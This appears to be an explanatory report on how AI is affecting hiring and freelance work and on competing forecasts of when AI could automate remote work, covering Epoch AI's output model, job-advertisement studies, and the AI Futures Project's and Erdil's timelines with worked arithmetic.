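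Customers may refuse to deal with AI even when it does the work well. According to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026), 38% of US job seekers say they have abandoned an application because it included an AI interview. In *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, Hayden Brown, Upwork's chief executive, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) that few businesses want to hand critical operations such as their website to AI-written code. She also said that clients' AI agents post jobs on Upwork for work they can't do themselves, so far without much success. Brown has a commercial interest in this view because Upwork earns its money from human freelancers, but the agents' job posts suggest that her clients do have work that AI can't do.

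### How long a firm takes to change

Few jobs consist only of work an AI agent could take over. An employer who wants to automate most of a job has to assign the remaining tasks to somebody and rewrite procedures designed for one person to do the whole job. According to Brown, 63% of Upwork's clients name a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle to this.

Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it loses about half its workforce in three years. If it replaces half of those who leave, it loses 27%. According to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), Aurélien Duthoit, an economist at the French credit insurer Coface, thinks firms may already be adjusting this way. His study found that firms were slowing recruitment more than laying people off, partly because they were still deciding how to use AI. ABC Color's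 *La IA frena la publicación de ofertas de empleo y contratación* (2026) reports the study's warning that a recession could speed up automation.

How long this takes is one of the main disputes between the camps Tawil describes. The "alarmed" expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years and employers to adopt it with little difficulty. The "patient" expect unreliable models and slow reorganisation to spread the change over several decades. New companies are the best reason to doubt the patient view. A firm that starts with AI agents has no old procedures to rewrite, and if it can undercut established firms, they will have to change faster or lose business.

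### If AI did all the remote work

The incentive to replace people also depends on how much the economy could gain from abundant, cheap remote work. To estimate this, Epoch AI had GPT-4o label every job task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, as remote or not. About 34% of the tasks could be done remotely. But all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, so in most occupations an employer would have to split the job before handing part of it to AI.

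An earlier study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that 37% of US jobs, which paid 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. Epoch AI suspects the difference comes from the standard used. Dingel and Neiman asked what people could do from home in a pandemic, when customers accepted a video call in place of a visit.

If AI made remote work abundant, work that requires a person on site could become the bottleneck. How severe the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can replace one kind of work with another. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to on-site work and firms respond by raising their ratio of remote to on-site work by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. If they raise the ratio by 4%, the elasticity is 4.

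If the elasticity is below 1, the cheaper kind of work shrinks as a share of the economy. Epoch AI's example is farming, which machines made so productive that it is now 1% to 2% of US output. If the elasticity is above 1, the share grows, as it did for textiles in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

With today's output set to 1, a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation is

output = (0.34 × r^ρ + 0.66 × n^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

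Here r is the growth in remote work and n the growth in on-site work. Epoch AI assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move to on-site work, which makes n about 1.26. If AI multiplies remote work by 100, the results are:

| Elasticity | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9× |
| 1 (the formula's limit) | 5.6× |
| 2 | 17× |
| 4 | 26× |
| 10 | 31× |

Epoch AI concluded that output would double at an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. If the growth took a decade, output would rise by about 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% a year in the second.

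Epoch AI considers high values of the elasticity more likely, mainly because of the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, while output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Part of that fall came from people who stopped working. Epoch AI argues that output should have fallen much more if remote work were a poor substitute for on-site work. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour, which are mostly between 1 and 3, or near 4 after a correction for publication bias. Its pessimistic lower limit is 0.5, a common estimate of the elasticity between food and everything else people buy.

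The pandemic is weaker evidence than it looks. Office workers did the same tasks from home, while nurses, drivers and warehouse staff kept going in. Output may have fallen only modestly because many tasks never needed an office. That doesn't show that a hundred times as much remote work could make up for a shortage of nurses. Official figures may also have missed a fall in quality, for example when doctors replaced examinations with video calls.

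Epoch AI raises both problems itself. On the first, it replies that if more tasks are remote than people thought, AI can automate more of them, so the gain is large either way. That is true, but the size of the gain varies greatly. If half of all work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output would roughly triple. Output would grow more than tenfold only if substitution were easy.

The low estimate has a weakness too, because it assumes that half of the displaced workers would find on-site jobs. If none did, output would rise by about 50% instead of nearly doubling, so retraining and moving people would matter almost as much as the AI. The calculation also assumes that there would be enough computers. Epoch AI estimated that ten billion digital workers would need about 250 million H100 chips. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, these would draw 350 gigawatts, about as much as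 350 large nuclear reactors produce, though newer chips would need less.

### Job advertisements after Claude Code 2.0

Borri and colleagues looked for early signs of replacement in 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed US companies. They first measured how strongly each company's share price moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents on OpenRouter, after adjusting for overall stock market movements. They classed a company as highly exposed if its shares tended to do well in weeks when agent use jumped.

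They then compared companies before and after September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. Before the release, exposure was unrelated to growth in advertisements. Over the following six months, each additional standard deviation of exposure, roughly the typical difference between a company and the average, was associated with 4.73% lower growth. After Borri and colleagues also controlled for exposure to AI in general, the figure was 4.15%, or about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 at an average company. General exposure had no significant link with advertisements.

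The decline was concentrated in less senior work. These estimates also allow for general exposure to AI:

| Kind of job advertised | Change in six-month growth per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Senior | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Not senior | −4.5% |
| Expects use of AI tools | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Doesn't mention AI tools | −5.2% |
| Remote or hybrid | −1.7% (not significant) |
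| On site | −4.5% |

Advertised wages didn't fall. The estimated decline in advertisements was smaller for remote jobs than for on-site ones, which casts doubt on the idea that agents were replacing remote workers. The difference is not statistically significant, and an accountant who must come to the office counts as on site here even if all the work is on a computer. But other results raise the same doubt. Advertisements for production and transport jobs fell about as much as those for office jobs, even though agents don't do physical work such as driving lorries. The effect was also largest in health care and negligible in technology. Some of the decline probably reflects something else about the exposed companies, such as a general drive to cut costs.

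The effect is also small so far. If a company normally replaces a fifth of its staff each year, hiring 4.73% fewer people would shrink its workforce by about 1% in a year. Over the same period, agents' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later, and the number of agent tokens grew about 200-fold.

The effect appears larger in Europe and isn't limited to beginners. Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs compared occupations within the same sector, using vacancies registered with the French public employment service. By the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch, IT-Online reports. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. In France, the shortfall was 14% for jobs requiring less than a year's experience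 and 16% for those requiring more than four years, but the difference was not significant.

Besides seniority, the two studies disagree about rankings of occupations by AI exposure. Borri and colleagues found that standard rankings did little to predict which US companies cut back, while the European result relies on such a ranking. The French decline began in the third quarter of 2023, when the best models could finish only tasks that take people a few minutes on METR's tests. AI that weak could make staff faster, or make employers hesitate to recruit, but it could hardly have taken over whole jobs. Coface doesn't claim to have isolated AI's contribution.

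According to Upwork (2026), Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises the company, and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and most reported that AI had little measurable impact on their firms. Executives may not notice when managers request fewer hires because of AI, but they would notice if it had replaced a department.

Output figures are consistent with both views. Ημέρα's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) cites an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, of finance, insurance, information technology and professional services. Employment in these sectors has fallen by only about 2% since late 2022, while real output has risen by about 16%, so each worker produces about 18% more. AI could explain part of that gain, as could the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

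All of this evidence also predates the newest models. The advertisements Borri and colleagues studied end in the summer of 2026, months before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

### Freelancers feel it first

Freelance markets should react sooner than payrolls, because a client can switch to AI for the next order without dismissing anyone. In WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), the economist Xiang Hui cited the "little friction in this marketplace" as a reason for studying Upwork.

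The smallest orders have declined most. Upwork told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to IT Business Net. At its competitor Fiverr, the number of active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, though some may have left for reasons other than AI. Spending per buyer rose by 12.9% to $373, at least partly because there were fewer buyers. Multiplying the number of buyers by spending per buyer shows that total spending fell by about 18%, so the higher average isn't evidence of a recovery in skilled work.

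The mix of work on the Polish platform Useme shifted in a similar way. Over a year, copywriting contracts fell by 12% and translation contracts by 14%, while the median value of a copywriting order rose by more than 22%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*. Video contracts rose by more than two thirds, even though AI was getting much better at video. Cheaper production seems to have brought in new customers faster than it removed the need for freelancers.

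OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found that demand was shifting between services and that clients were combining skills in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related advertisements had fixed budgets about 52% higher than others posted in the same month and category, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work put in about 41% more hours over the first 90 days, so the larger budgets seem to pay mainly for larger jobs. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, and it leaves out jobs that clients never posted because they used AI instead.

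Those missing orders are the hardest part of replacement to measure. A shop owner who once paid a freelancer $200 for a logo may now make one with AI in an evening. The freelancer loses the work, even though the AI needed the owner's help and couldn't have run the freelancer's business. An employee whose tasks shrink in the same way usually stays on the payroll and does other work, at least until the firm next decides whether to fill a vacancy.

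## When do forecasters expect AI to be able to do remote work?

Forecasts from the past two years range from 2027 to the 2050s. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The median expert on a panel surveyed in spring 2026 expects something similar in 2050, if it comes this century. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI research. Forecasters who give early dates expect AI to take over that research first and then learn other skills quickly.

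### The main forecasts

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A SAR could replace the best human AI researchers but might not be able to do an accountant's job. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

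Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ajeya Cotra of METR has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

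Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had a median forecast of February 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as of September 4, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. AGI usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, but definitions vary. The forecast predates METR's November report on Anthropic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is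 2050.

Multiplying the two answers to account for the condition gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the date with even odds is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% chance and a median of 2047.

The definition makes these dates later, since a single occupation that AI can't yet do is enough to delay AGI, even after AI can do most remote jobs. The survey also closed on May 11, before the strongest models of 2026 came out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both groups had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

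Erdil (2025) made the forecast that most directly addresses remote work, though it is older. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, his median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date | Spread | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | Not a single figure | Trends and a simulation |
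| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and a simulation |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | | Forecasters' judgement |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | February 2033 | | Pooled predictions |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 | Survey |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Survey |
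| Erdil, April 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 | 30% by 2035 | Revenue and compute trends |

### Trends, simulations and surveys

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a quantity that grows steadily and a guess at the level that corresponds to the milestone. Then

years left = log(level needed / level now) / log(growth per year)

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when AGI would arrive using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she took a weighted average of five guesses at how much effective compute AGI would need, some based on the human brain, and estimated that it would arrive in the 2050s.

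Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are less sensitive to errors in the level of effective compute it needs than to errors in how fast that compute grows. With tenfold growth a year, AGI is six years away if it needs a million times today's level, and nine if it needs a billion times, so a thousandfold error moves the date by only three years. With threefold growth, AGI is about 13 years away at the lower level and 19 at the higher.

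A simulation of the research process lets the growth rate change, so it can capture the feedback loop in AI research, which a straight-line extrapolation misses. But it requires a number for every relationship it models, and many of those numbers are guesses.

Combining a panel's forecasts into a median avoids choosing a formula. Each panellist can take into account anything from regulation to a war over Taiwan, and the median limits the influence of extreme answers. But the median has no stated mechanism, so nobody can work out how much a new result should change it.

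Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also tracks AI progress by comparing events with *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario he and his colleagues published in 2025. In August 2026 he estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which implied an Automated Coder (AC) in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would have implied early 2028.

### Three numbers that give May 2028

An AC is AI that a leading AI company would value more than its human programmers. To predict when one will arrive, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one measures AI's contribution. They assume that this contribution grows exponentially:

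months until AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is uplift today, U is the uplift at which an AC exists, and d is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

Along the way, uplift reaches 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028. More than half of the total rise comes in the last seven months, so a forecaster looking only at the level of uplift in mid-2027 could easily think an AC was still far off.

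None of the three inputs was measured directly. For present uplift, Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's second trial with programmers as roughly a lower bound. The average in Anthropic's staff survey was 4, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was well above Anthropic's long-run trend. If it had arrived when the trend predicted a model that capable, the doubling time would have been about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

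Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

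The definition of the milestone hardly affects the forecast date, though people argue about it most. AI's present uplift to programmers matters far more when it is low, because going from 1.04 to 1.2 takes more than two doublings of the gain above 1. Better trials of how much AI helps programmers today would therefore narrow this forecast more than further debate about what counts as an AC.

### The full AI Futures Model

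The simple formula treats growth in uplift as fixed. In the full AI Futures Model, automation first spreads through coding and then improves research taste, the skill of choosing useful experiments. Both make effective compute grow faster, while limits on chips and human labour slow it. Uplift minus one doubles faster as an AC gets close, because AI is taking over the last coding tasks that still needed people. The simulation calculates the uplift at which an AC exists, 32 in the median case, rather than taking it as an input.

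The model still needs to know how much effective compute an AC requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes three ways to set this:

- Coding uplift gets the most weight, because it is clearest what level would correspond to an AC.
- Company revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company with an AC.
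- METR's time horizon is easier to measure, but nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to finish before it counts as an AC. It's possible that no finite length would be enough.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave nearly the same date. He took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, but it is a weak reason because he guessed all the inputs himself, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices, although they tried to make them before looking at the results.

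Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by judgement, giving these dates for an AC in August:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for training data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. The three use the same model and most of the same evidence, but their 90% dates differ by 40 years. Their estimates of how soon an AC could arrive are much closer.

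All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until August, the group hadn't settled whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention, and some authors had been assuming there would be none.

### How METR's report moved the dates

The biggest reason for the November update was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is close to 2^0.8 = 1.74, which assumes that the effects of the causes multiply. Assuming that they add gives the 1.8 calculated earlier, but the difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

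The figure surprised the group. Under Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So the forecasters ran the model with many combinations of inputs and kept the runs that matched METR's figure. In those runs, the median date for reaching a SAR was February 2027.

Keeping only the runs that match November is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is broadly right and only its inputs were off. If the model's structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match November for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 badly. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have shown a speed-up of at least 1.7, and most of those would have combined several unusual inputs. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

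Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026, moved the dates later because it implied slower growth than in a typical run. But two data points are still consistent with very different growth paths. Under the two conditions, the extra speed rises from 0.2 to 0.7 times the normal rate in six months. If it keeps growing by the same factor every six months, progress will be 9.6 times as fast as normal by November 2027, but only 2.7 times as fast if it grows by the same amount each time.

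The group also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
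| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's figure | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. For ECI, one date assumes that staff reports are accurate, and the other assumes that all of the meaningful automation happened in the past year.

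Apart from the filtered model, these results fall within about a year of each other, but this makes the forecast look more certain than it is because several of them use Anthropic's data from the same few months. If 2026 was an unusually good year for Anthropic, or if its staff overstate their speed-up, several of the dates will be too early. Most of these methods also leave out further acceleration from automation, and that omission would make the dates too late. The update makes a good case that a SAR in 2027 is a serious possibility, but a less convincing case that one is more likely than not. thezvi's estimate of somewhat under 50% seems easier to defend.

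### The case for the 2040s

Erdil's argument for later dates starts with the value of remote work. US jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled that up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, and estimated that remote work is worth about $20 trillion a year globally. He then calculated that Nvidia's revenue, a rough measure of what the world spends on AI, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run rate.

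He expected growth to slow, as it did for the internet industry. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

How much difference this makes depends on the size of the slowdown. Going from about $100 billion, roughly what the world spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, to $20 trillion takes 7.6 doublings. If the first takes a year and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total is

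years = (r^7.6 − 1) / (r − 1)

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |

Erdil wrote that any slowdown from the exponential trend would lead to multi-decade timelines, but on these figures that holds only if growth slows by roughly a fifth or more with each doubling. Such a slowdown is plausible but far from certain. It hadn't happened at Anthropic by August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues estimated that the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, though they too expected growth to slow soon. One company can also grow faster than its industry by taking customers from rivals.

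Second, Erdil expected AI to need at least as much computation as a human brain when it first becomes able to do all remote work. He based this on Moravec's paradox, the pattern that machines have a huge advantage at tasks the human brain didn't evolve to do well, such as arithmetic, and a much smaller one at tasks it did. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks done by AI agents.

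If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, one two-thousandth as many. Erdil calculated that $10 trillion a year could buy enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations a second by about 2045, more than ten times the total for all human brains. If growth is steady until then, chips would match human brains around 2040.

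That date depends heavily on how much computation a digital worker needs. Erdil's figure comes to about one H100 chip per worker. Epoch AI's estimate in the previous section, ten billion digital workers on 250 million chips, comes to 40 workers per chip. With that figure and the same growth in chips, there could be as many digital workers as people in the world around 2032. Only a fraction of people work remotely, so AI could match the number of remote workers earlier still.

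Erdil's third argument concerns the feedback loop. He thought AI would not master research much earlier than other remote work, because a researcher's job is about as messy. He also expected research to run short of real-world data and chips for experiments, however many AI researchers a company had. He thought many important software improvements work only at large scale, so a company needs large experiments to find them. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

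METR's findings count against part of this argument. Erdil didn't expect progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, but Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled in speed well before that. Still, a doubling is far short of tenfold, and Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing. The claim that limits on chips and data would eventually stop a runaway acceleration is untested, and it remains the best reason to expect that AI won't be able to do remote work until the 2030s or 2040s.

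*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least a decade after his date for remote work.

### From AI research to ordinary jobs

The AC and SAR dates are forecasts about AI companies. An AI that designs better training methods might still not know how to handle an awkward client or a supplier who bills twice. In the table above, only the forecasts for TED-AI, the panel's version of AGI and Erdil's full automation clearly cover remote work in general.

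The AI Futures Project expects a TED-AI to follow soon after a SAR, because a company with a SAR would use it to build the better AI. A TED-AI could also do AI research, so the chance of a SAR before 2028 must be at least as high as the chance of a TED-AI. A forecaster who gives a 65% chance to a TED-AI by then is therefore assuming that it would usually follow a SAR within months.

How fast that goes depends on what the other skills require. Suppose a SAR arrives at the end of 2027, and ordinary remote jobs still need what would once have been ten years of progress. If research then runs ten times as fast, that progress takes one year. If a shortage of chips and workplace data limits the speedup to three times, it takes until early 2031. Each new generation also has to be trained before it can be used, and the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower when the group added this step to its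 model in August. Halstead allowed for delays the model leaves out by requiring at least six months between an AC and a TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations.

Erdil also expects a short gap, but for the opposite reason. If research is as hard to automate as other remote work, AI will automate both late and at about the same time.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to finish eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both expect AGI about two decades later. Part of that gap comes from the strict definition of AGI, but the panel evidently also thinks AI will program well long before it can do every office job competently.

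A forecast that a reader quotes on Astral Codex Ten also distinguishes between AI being able to do jobs and actually doing them. It gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. According to the reader, in the forecast's central scenario it then takes up to ten years before AI is actually doing half of them.

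## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a year or two have been informative. Most of those that came due in 2025 and 2026 were accurate or predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts of when AI could replace remote workers are much less reliable. They depend on assumptions that no measurement has settled, such as how long a task an AI must be able to finish to replace a worker, and leading forecasters have moved their dates by years within a few months.

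### From 16 hours to a working year

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose an AI could replace an employee once it had a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates it has since 2023, that would take about 30 months, until October 2028. If it doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, that would take about 49 months, until May 2030.

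Most employers would want better than even odds. By METR's formula, requiring a success rate of p adds this many doublings, where β is the slope of the success curve:

log₂(p / (1 − p)) / β

Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which implies a slope of about 1. At that slope, requiring 80% success adds two doublings, and requiring 99% adds 6.6. Growth could also speed up or slow down. The table changes one assumption at a time.

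| Assumption | Doublings | Months at 131 days each | Months at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success, steady growth | 7.0 | 30 | 49 |
| 80% success | 9.0 | 39 | 63 |
| 99% success | 13.6 | 59 | 95 |
| Target of one month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 15 | 24 |
| Target of ten years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 44 | 72 |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 7.0 | 22 | 36 |
| Each doubling 10% slower than the last | 7.0 | 41 | 66 |

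These dates run from July 2027 to March 2034, and combining assumptions makes the range much wider. A one-month target gives May 2027 if doublings take 131 days at first and keep getting faster. A ten-year target at 99% success gives 2049 if doublings take seven months at first and keep getting slower.

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder (AC). In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wondered whether the required 80% horizon was one month or 100 years. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, he had cut his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change was a matter of judgement, but it brings his forecast date for AC forward by about six months, given his doubling time of four months.

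Whether growth accelerates matters even more. The forecasters argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. In the table's accelerating case with 131-day doublings, the horizon becomes infinite within 43 months. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with steady exponential growth in his December 2025 model, the date for an AC moved five years later, to 2034. With steady four-month doublings, it was 2030.

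The starting point for a forecast depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The group had expected it to be about four times as long. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon one-half to one-third as long as METR's. At 131 days per doubling, these differences would make the forecast dates 19 months earlier for the easily checked tasks and four to seven months later for the randomly selected ones. Naam's much larger gap, a factor of 33 to 41, would delay the dates by nearly two years if it stayed constant, and by more if it keeps growing, as he argues it will.

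### AI 2027 against events

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 made numerical predictions that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario, and estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at roughly 70% to 90%.

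Among the benchmarks, the largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June but did so in October. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Actual revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario's largest company had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

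The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories such as revenue and compute. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and the project didn't want those to dominate. METR's 80% time horizon received two grades. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published chart, which contained an error.

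AI's effect on research speed also scored badly in February. One of the forecasters explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. But by November, according to Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's findings at Anthropic, AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had not expected until five months later.

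In the scenario, the rapid takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. If real progress continues at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, the takeoff begins after 21 months divided by that fraction. That puts the start in December 2027 at 65% of the scenario's pace, August 2027 at 75% and March 2027 at 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow. Allowing for that moved the estimated start from late 2027 to mid-2028.

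Kokotajlo's earlier record is also good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds his 2021 forecast of the following five years mostly right. Among the errors it lists, American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he expected. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. One forecaster's success is limited evidence, though, since people pay more attention to forecasters who turned out to be right.

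### Later, then earlier again

The same forecasters moved their dates for automated coding later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 | |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model in which early automation helps research less |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
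| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) | METR's report on Anthropic |

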